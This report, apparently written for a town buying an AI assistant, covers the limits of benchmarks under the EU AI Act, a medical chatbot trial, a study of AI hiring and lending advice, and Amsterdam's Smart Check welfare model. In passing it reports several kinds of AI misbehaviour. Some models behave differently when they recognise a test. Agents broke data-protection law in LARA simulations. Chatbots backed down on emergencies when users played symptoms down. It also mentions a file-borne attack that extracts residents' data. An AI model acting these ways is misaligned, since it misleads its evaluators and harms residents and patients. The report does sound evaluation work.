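Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation, as most benchmark developers do. Their scores, like the model makers' own results, therefore don't account for the supplier's standing instructions, search function and filters.

A model that always denies being human in the disclosure test may stop doing so once the supplier instructs it to play "Anna from the town hall" and never break character. A model that scores lower on the test may do well if its instructions require it to introduce itself as a computer program. In both cases, the published score would misstate how the product behaves.

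Filters have similar effects. Suppose a model gives an offensive reply in one of every 1,000 conversations and the product's filter catches nine in ten of these replies. Residents then see an offensive reply in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the product is better than the model's toxicity score suggests. But the same filter might react to violent words and block a woman who describes her partner's violence while asking for emergency housing, and a toxicity benchmark would record that refusal as a success.

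The search function matters most for factual questions. A general-knowledge exam measures what the model has retained from training, but a well-designed benefits chatbot answers from the town's own documents, so a model with a modest exam score may be adequate for this work.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour on a familiar benchmark is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

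The supplier can solve part of this problem by running the benchmark questions on the finished assistant, with all its instructions and filters switched on. The 74 disclosure questions would take an afternoon at most, and the result would apply to the product the town is buying. The town should specify this test in the tender, because suppliers otherwise tend to quote the model's published score.

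### Exams and office work

Many benchmarks are exams, partly because a computer can mark an exam in seconds. Office work rarely consists of questions that have one correct answer and come with all the necessary facts.

Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match to mark at least some replies, which means that a reply counts as correct only if it is identical to the expected one. This works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, but not for a summary of a housing claim, which can be worded well in many ways and can fail because of one missing fact.

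In a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues, researchers compared what clinicians wanted AI to do with the clinical benchmarks available. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and there were none for the tasks clinicians requested most urgently. The researchers thought similar gaps were likely in many other fields.

A benefits office would learn more by testing the assistant on real claims and having an experienced clerk grade its summaries. Even that test would measure only how the assistant performs alone, whereas in the office a clerk will read each summary and may either catch its mistakes or trust it too much.

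### Benchmarks as legal evidence

Eriksson and colleagues point out that the Act itself refers to benchmarks, both in Article 15(2), on measuring the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, and in the rules for identifying the most capable general-purpose models. So a provider may reasonably ask whether a good score on COMPL-AI would prove that it complies.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that the Act leaves the details to harmonised standards and to benchmarks that others have yet to develop. One document in preparation is a technical report on accuracy in language tasks.

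A harmonised standard brings the presumption of compliance, which *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes as a shift in the burden of evidence. COMPL-AI has no such status, and its developers state that it is not official auditing software. A provider that submits a COMPL-AI score must still explain why those tests and that level of performance suit the system's intended purpose, which would be difficult for a product that ranks housing claims.

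BNP Paribas's dashboard shows how easily people can give a score more authority than it deserves. It condenses four requirements into a single gauge from 0 to 100, with coloured bands. Quériaux and colleagues are careful to describe the scores as technical proxies and the band limits as policy choices, neither of which comes from the Act.

They ran four small models, which scored between 58.9 and 67.0. More than half of each total, 34.6 points, was the same for every model. A substitute check gave all four a perfect score for robustness, and the privacy score came from a scan of invented bank documents that did not involve the models. The dashboard now marks substitute checks because a reviewer at the bank once mistook one for a proper measurement.

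Clear presentation helps. Ten people, nine of them AI researchers, answered factual questions about a set of results, all using the raw files first and then the dashboard. They got 45 per cent right with the files and 70 per cent with the dashboard, though practice may explain some of the improvement. If such readers still get three answers in ten wrong, a town should not expect its procurement officer to interpret a page of scores unaided.

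Some newer tests measure legal compliance more directly. LARA, built by the European non-profit Aithos, places AI agents in simulated workplace situations and checks whether they break the GDPR or the AI Act. Electronic Specifier's *AI giants break EU laws in real-world tests* reports that Aithos put twelve leading models through more than 3,000 scenarios, and that the best model broke the law in 46 per cent of cases and the worst in 93 per cent.

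These figures are alarming, and a test of conduct at work is more relevant to a town than an exam. But the percentages depend on which situations the testers chose, so they don't measure how often an agent would break the law in an ordinary week. The headline's "real-world tests" were simulations. The legal duties fall on providers and deployers and depend on the safeguards they put around the agent, so an agent's breach in a simulation doesn't establish that any provider or deployer broke the law. The results are a good reason to test an agent in the town's own set-up before giving it access to personal data.

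A bad score may carry more legal weight than a good one. Suppose a supplier's model scored badly on resistance to hostile instructions, and the town knew this but let residents upload files anyway. If someone then used a file to extract another family's data, the score would be evidence that the town had been warned. A good score would be weaker evidence in the town's defence, because the town would have to show that the test covered the kind of attack that occurred.

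### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, because a town that ignored them would waste money on trials of unsuitable products. Their great advantage is that they are cheap to run. Quériaux and colleagues ran fifteen benchmarks on a small model in 85 minutes on an Apple computer, using 0.0169 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than one cent at ordinary European electricity prices. Larger models and fuller tests cost more, but still far less than paying clerks to mark several hundred summaries.

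Benchmarks are also repeatable, at least when their developers publish the code and questions. A competitor, journalist or university can then rerun the test and challenge the result, which they can't do with a supplier's assurance that its customers are satisfied.

Using the same questions for every model makes comparisons fairer, including comparisons between a model and a modified version of it. INSAIT reports that DeepSeek's models produced toxic text less often on COMPL-AI than the Llama and Qwen models they were based on. A town whose supplier has adapted an open model could ask for the same comparison, because further training can make a model behave worse than the original.

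Benchmarks are most useful for ruling models out. A model that fails an easy, relevant test has a real weakness, but a pass may only mean that the test was easy. If a supplier offers a public chatbot built on a model that wrongly answers 47 of 74 questions about whether it is human, the town can, without running a local trial, drop the product from its shortlist or require the supplier to show that the finished chatbot does better.

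The same approach works after launch. When the supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, the supplier can rerun a fixed set of benchmarks the same day, and a sharp fall in scores would justify keeping the old version until someone finds the cause. The benefits office would still have to repeat its own test if the scores were unchanged, because the new version may have become worse at something the benchmarks don't cover.

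## Two experiments on people working with AI advice

Most benchmarks test a model alone, but the clerks and residents who use it may correct its mistakes, ignore its good advice or add mistakes of their own. Two large experiments have measured how accurate people are when they work with AI advice. In one, members of the public asked chatbots for medical advice. In the other, professionals received AI recommendations on whom to hire or lend money to. The AI made neither group more accurate.

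### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from treating yourself at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case.

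The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all leading models when the trial ran in autumn 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had considered. Each participant handled at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

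The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people using a model |
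| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group's 48 per cent is an upper limit, calculated from the published finding that its members had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

The right-hand column matters more to a patient than the most striking result, the gap between 95 and 35 per cent, because someone can call an ambulance in time without knowing the name of the illness. The gap in that column is much smaller, partly because the models were not very good at this task even with all the facts. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. On this measure, using a chatbot had no detectable benefit or harm compared with using a search engine.

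### Where the conversations went wrong

In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In at least a third of all cases, the model probably mentioned one but the participant left it out of the final response.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added the missing symptoms. Doctors are trained to ask for such details because patients may not know which ones matter. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be.

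The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling the Australian emergency number. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one chatbot reply correctly recommended emergency care and the other told the participant to lie down in a dark room.

Participants were poor at picking out the relevant suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by choosing from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

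A benefits chatbot could fail at the same two points. A resident may not tell it that her son has moved back in. Or it may list three kinds of support, only one of which fits her situation, and she applies for the wrong one. If the town checked only whether the reply contained the right answer, it would count the second conversation as a success.

### Exam scores and simulated patients

The researchers checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it answered that scenario correctly.

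Exam scores were largely unrelated to how people performed, so a buyer could not have used them to tell which scenarios would cause trouble. Lowering every score by the same amount would have corrected the problem only if the scores had simply been too high.

Simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly, even though they hold a conversation. In 300 simulated conversations, they named a relevant condition far more often than real people did, and their results on this task were unrelated to real people's. Their choices of step were only weakly related to real people's choices. They also varied too little, choosing the right step either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. A likely reason is that a language model playing a patient is given the whole scenario, reports it clearly and interprets the reply correctly. A supplier may well find real faults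 by testing a chatbot on simulated residents, but the success rate is weak evidence of how real residents would fare.

### Whether newer models would change the result

All three models in the trial are more than two years old and much weaker than current ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether the people using those models would benefit.

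A better model could reduce the loss at the start of the conversation by asking for details the patient has left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this stage the "preformulation gap", because most tests begin with a case that someone has already organized. The paper tests whether models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans. It tests them with and without a short standing instruction, and a town could easily make the same comparison for its own chatbot.

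Newer models can still fail later in a conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the open medical model MedGemma, with more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy at first, but were prone to back down when the simulated user played the symptoms down or mentioned the cost of a wasted trip. Satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal this fault, because a user who wants reassurance will find the reassuring reply helpful. The users were simulated, so the tests show that the fault exists but not how often real patients would trigger it. The same fault could arise at the benefits office if a resident calls an eviction notice "just another letter from the landlord".

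The form of the reply matters too. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a user writes only that they feel dizzy. The right next step is to ask a question, but in the sample reply it comes at the end, after much relevant medical information, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

Such results also depend on how the tester asks the question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five leading models had a combined score of 63.6 per cent in one format and 70.1 per cent in another. All four of these studies used written or simulated cases, so they cannot show whether the gap between a model and the people using it has narrowed.

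People with relevant training may benefit more from using a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students with a language model got 77.5 per cent of diagnoses right, and 34 without one got 32.4 per cent. An experienced benefits clerk is arguably more like these students than like a worried member of the public. But training does not guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

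### Hiring and lending with AI recommendations

The clerk in a benefits office is supposed to check the AI as well as learn from it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and designed the study with the AI Act's oversight rules in mind.

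The researchers first created applicants whose real performance they knew. In Italy and Germany, 528 people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. The participants also received a small loan that tripled in value, and could repay any amount they chose.

The team used these results to train random forests, prediction models that are much simpler than a language model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the two versions. The "generic" AI included gender and nationality among its inputs. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score.

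The team then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the same two countries. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had actually performed.

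### How the advice changed decisions

The AI Act names automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, as a danger that human overseers must be able to guard against. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting useful advice because it comes from a machine. Gaudeul and colleagues found more algorithm aversion than automation bias. Even when the AI's grades strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

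Lenders with the generic AI got back 110 points on a loan of 100, about the same as lenders without AI. They would have got back 120 if they had always followed the AI's recommendation. The real advantage of always following it may be smaller, because the team had no separate data on which to test the AI's predictions.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI just as often as the fair one. The Joint Research Centre's summaries emphasize different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasizes that they were equally likely to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one. Both statements are accurate, but either one alone would mislead a reader.

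Advice that people mostly ignore can still harm a group if the few choices it changes (say, 5 in 100) all go against that group. In the experiment, professionals with the generic AI chose Italian applicants less often than those who decided alone. The shift was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when working without AI.

The effect on gender is less clear. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. According to the conference paper, the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women, but the longer report's detailed analysis shows this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals.

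A fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not stop German professionals from preferring German applicants either. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers override AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Their data support the slightly weaker claim that the fair AI neither removed existing bias nor made it worse, since the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

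### What the professionals said about their reasons

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who thought aloud while choosing between applicants. Several put their employer's interests before fairness. One German banker asked whose perspective to take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants would also accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

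The volunteers were happy to let AI process data, but trusted themselves more to judge people. They thought they could see how facts about an applicant fitted together, and doubted a machine could rate an interview. They also wanted reasons for the grades, clearer guidance on when to override them, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but their answers suggest why a warning about discrimination had so little effect. An overseer who thinks the job is to protect the employer may not see the bias as an error.

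Overseers' self-assessments are a poor guide to what they do. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who did not say so. Those given the discriminatory AI rated it no less fair than the others rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them about its bias. Research on health chatbots has a similar weakness. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, survey and experimental evidence on self-triage rests largely on what people say they intend to do. So if a town's clerks say in a survey that they check every summary carefully, the town has learned little about how many errors they catch.

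### An overseer on paper

The discriminatory advice influenced who got the job or the loan, even though many of these professionals seemed well qualified to oversee an AI system. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, 44 per cent had more than five years' experience and 55 per cent often used decision support systems. They could reject any recommendation without asking a superior, and they knew what was wrong with the generic AI. A town that gave such a person enough time and some training on its system would probably satisfy the wording of Article 26(2) on human oversight.

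The report says it "overturns" the assumption that human oversight will automatically counteract bias in AI. It is a strong counterexample, but it is less clear whether oversight would fail as badly in a benefits office, because the experiment differed from office work in several ways.

The most important difference is that the overseers in the experiment had no way to recognise a bad recommendation except by its treatment of gender and nationality. Professionals without AI chose no better than chance, which isn't surprising, since age and income are poor guides to how fast someone can add. Several participants complained about being given information such as income for a hiring decision, and asked for a CV or details of an applicant's family. A benefits clerk, by contrast, has the claim file and the housing rules, and can find out that a summary has left out a disabled child.

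The stakes were also low. Professionals earned around five euros on average, and nobody's career or home depended on the result. Real consequences might make people more careful, but they might also make them more reluctant to override the system's advice, because a clerk who wrongly overrides a ranking has to explain the mistake, while one who follows a wrong ranking can blame the system. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

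The same objection applies to the medical trial. Participants received £2.25 and imagined their symptoms. A real patient might take more care over the conversation, or be too frightened to think clearly, and could tell the chatbot things about their body that a written scenario leaves out. But the control group also imagined its symptoms, so the artificial setting does not explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions.

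Neither experiment tested whether training helps. The professionals received an explanation of the AI, but they did not practise spotting its errors or find out how they had done. A week of practice with feedback could well have improved their decisions. It is also unclear how far the results apply to a language model's fluent summary, which may be more persuasive than plus and minus grades in a table. The town can answer both questions for its own office by measuring how many errors its clerks catch.

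### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give clerks work containing a known error and count how often they notice it. The office takes closed cases in which staff already know the decisive fact, and prepares a summary of each that leaves that fact out. Ideally it uses omissions that the assistant made in an earlier trial, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. It changes the names, adds the cases to the clerks' normal queue and makes sure that none of the resulting decisions is issued.

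Suppose the assistant leaves out a decisive fact in 2 summaries out of 100. To stay below the benefits office's limit of 1 overlooked fact in 200 cases, clerks have to catch more than three quarters of these omissions. If they catch 45 out of 60 planted omissions, their true rate could plausibly be between 62 and 85 per cent. They would then overlook between 1 fact in about 130 cases and 1 in about 330, so the town cannot yet say that it meets the limit. If they catch 54 out of 60, the plausible range starts at about 80 per cent, which supports the claim that the town meets the limit if it has measured the assistant's error rate well.

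The test can easily make the office look more careful than it is. Clerks will read more closely than usual if they know the test is under way, or if the office plants so many errors that they keep finding them. It is better to spread a small number over several months. The office should tell staff and their representatives that it runs such tests, but not when. It should use the results to judge the procedure and not individual clerks, who might otherwise put their effort into hunting for planted cases.

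The same method would work for the ranking system. In its rights assessment, the town plans for two senior clerks to reread 25 low-ranked claims each week. If a supervisor slips in one urgent past claim most weeks, the town will know after a year whether the clerks catch urgent claims. The clerks would also get the feedback that the professionals in the experiment asked for, and they would get it within days, whereas an employer may wait months to learn whether a new hire was a good choice.

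### Override rates

Counting how often clerks depart from the AI's suggestion is even easier, because the software can do it, but the figure is ambiguous on its own. The table shows three imaginary clerks who each review the same 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions, of which 100 are wrong.

| Clerk's habit | Overrides | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions spoiled | Wrong decisions in the end |
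|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides only the errors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these clerks both override the AI in 10 per cent of cases, but one prevents every error and the other does more damage than a clerk who never reads the file. To tell them apart, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including some where the clerk agreed with the AI. An override rate close to zero is still a useful warning if the town knows from its own tests that the assistant is often wrong.

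Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations record the reasons for overrides and review them for bias, because human overseers may introduce discrimination that the AI did not. A benefits office could compare how often its clerks move claims in fluent German and claims in halting German up the list. If the claims in halting German are misplaced more often but corrected less often, the clerks are contributing to the unequal treatment.

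### Testing a chatbot on residents

No clerk checks the website chatbot's answers before residents see them, so the town has to test residents and the chatbot together. The medical trial is a good model. The town could write ten situations based on real questions from its counter, then ask one group to deal with them using the chatbot and another using the existing website and telephone line. It would score what people decided to do, such as which form to send and by what date, rather than the quality of the chatbot's replies.

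The sample can be smaller than the researchers', but a small one will detect only large effects. With 100 people in each group and one situation per person, chance alone can produce a difference of 13 or 14 percentage points. Such a test is not very expensive. Payments to the 1,298 participants in the medical trial, at £2.25 each, came to less than £3,000, not counting platform charges or staff time.

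Recruitment needs more thought than the budget. Bean and colleagues recruited their participants through an online research platform and required them to speak English. People who struggle with English or with computers were therefore unlikely to take part, and a chatbot may work worst for them. A town that wants to know how well its chatbot works for these people will have to recruit them at its service counter.

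## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: fair in tests, biased in the pilot

Even careful tests on past cases may not predict how a system will treat new applicants. Amsterdam found this in 2023 with Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. After a correction, the model treated Dutch and foreign applicants about equally in the city's tests. But in a live pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones, and women more often than men.

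Smart Check was a statistical model built for a single task, not general-purpose AI. It matters to a town with an AI assistant because the public can see evidence about Smart Check from both before and during its use, which is rare. Amsterdam gave the model's code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was, to the newsroom's knowledge, the first of its kind.

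The pilot took place before the AI Act existed. Today the model would almost certainly be high-risk under Annex III's entry on public benefits, and Amsterdam would be its provider as well as its deployer.

### What the model predicted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review. The city's model, Smart Check, was supposed to replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

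The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

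The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the case merited investigation, another investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which it had labelled as worthwhile or not. An investigation could be labelled worthwhile because of a paperwork error, so "fraud model" is a loose description. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

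### Who was wrongly flagged

The table converts Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the original model into numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| **Wrongly flagged as a share of:** | | |
| everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
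| those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and they also fared worse on two of the three error measures. Dutch applicants fared worse on the third, the false discovery rate, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An official could therefore have used accurate figures to claim or deny bias against either group.

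Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but equalising this share leaves other differences in place. If the city had cut the wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 and nothing else had changed, the false positive shares would have been equal. But a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. The gap in the false discovery rate would have grown, to 28 per cent for non-Dutch applicants against 40 per cent for Dutch applicants.

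Better programming could not remove this conflict, because a group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. If two groups differ in the share that needs no investigation, their false positive rates and false positive shares cannot both be equal unless the model wrongly flags nobody.

The choice of fairness measure is therefore political. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, that such measures can never replace the legal test for discrimination. A court also asks whether a difference in treatment serves a legitimate aim and whether the means are appropriate and necessary.

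### The first bias and its correction

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

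The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few authorities do before automating a task. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 past investigations of people with a Western nationality, 40 of them worthwhile, and 100 of people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worthwhile. In the standard method, each worthwhile non-Western case counts as 0.83 of a case and each other non-Western case as 1.25. Each worthwhile Western case counts as 1.25 and each other Western case as 0.83. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 worthwhile cases and 50 others, so features that mainly separate the two groups are less useful for predicting which investigations are worthwhile.

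Reweighting balances the training data, but this does not guarantee balanced results for new applicants. In an example in *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper on a software toolkit, women were about 20 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income, and reweighting brought the difference close to zero. However, the example measures that difference on the reweighted training data, where the method is bound to succeed. The city had reason to be careful, because a researcher named Goedhart, in a study completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020, concluded that such formulas don't always deliver what they promise and that much depends on the quality of the original data. CBS, the Dutch statistics office, describes her study in *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*.

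In Amsterdam's tests, the correction seemed to work. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. The city wrote in the public Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". The entry now lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still contains that claim and omits the pilot's results.

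Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that the reweighting meant to correct bias widened this gap. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

### Advice and objections

Amsterdam's data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council considered the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory. It also thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data this way when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

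The council objected mainly to the project itself, but the city responded by removing age and some other variables from the model, then continued. Article 27 of the AI Act would not have required the city to consult the council.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality might make the model fairer to migrants as a whole but leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such a bias is harder to detect in smaller groups. If a pilot includes 80 migrant women and the model wrongly flags eight of them, the true rate of wrongful flags could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 per cent.

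Elected politicians had little say at this stage. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months between April and August 2023 (the published accounts give different dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

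Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that wrong flags fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a system that flags more people and is right about as often as before must wrongly flag more of them. The reporters' version deserves more weight because they published their code and the totals behind it. But they relied on officials to run the tests, and when the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results.

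The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it sounds. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's article instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city council backed the alderman's decision the following April. By the city's rough estimate, the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

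### Why the results moved

Nobody has established why the bias reversed, but there are several plausible causes, and they may have acted together.

The pilot had different applicants from the tests. Most of the test applications dated from 2021, when the pandemic was still affecting who lost work, while those in the pilot dated from 2023. If the 2023 applicants differed in their assets or housing, the model's features may no longer have separated sound applications from faulty ones in the same way.

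The training data differed even more from live applications. They covered only people staff had already chosen to investigate, and more than half of those cases were labelled worthwhile. Under the old process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 425, of which 125 (29 per cent) are wrong. If only 100 do, the same model flags 285, of which 225 (79 per cent) are wrong.

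These invented figures exaggerate what happened in Amsterdam, where the share of the model's flags that were justified stayed close to the share for caseworkers. But the same mechanism probably explains why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold might not have removed the new bias, however.

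The labels may explain part of that bias. They recorded only investigators' conclusions about the people they chose to investigate. Weerts notes that selective checks on one group uncover more violations in that group, which distorts the picture of it. A model trained on such records can learn investigators' habits as well as applicants' mistakes. Staff also judged whether the pilot's flags were correct, and they may have judged some groups more strictly than others. The pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been earlier. That could be a coincidence, or it could mean that part of the pattern came from the applicants or the staff rather than the model.

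Chance may also have played a part. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. With numbers like these, the true rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from 8 per cent below the men's to 60 per cent above it. If wrong flags were two or three times as common, the same 22 per cent difference would be harder to attribute to chance. This uncertainty makes it more reasonable that the city called its bias analysis inconclusive, but an inconclusive analysis is a poor basis for investigating people.

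### Did the safeguards work?

One reading is that the safeguards worked. The city tested for bias, found some, corrected it, piloted the system with a limited number of people and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

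Critics argue that the aim was wrong from the start. De Zwart told the reporters that the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested that the city instead look for people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by public authorities, and wants them to stop using such systems in the meantime (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says it is a difficult question whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all, and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud.

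The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect people, but it is unclear whether this covers selecting people for extra checks. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, describes two conflicting opinions. The Dutch state's lawyers thought the restriction probably applies. The data protection authority thought public bodies could avoid it by meeting five conditions, including regular checks for discrimination during use and meaningful human involvement before any consequences. Çapkurt finds the authority's advice questionable, partly because it overlooks further requirements in human rights law.

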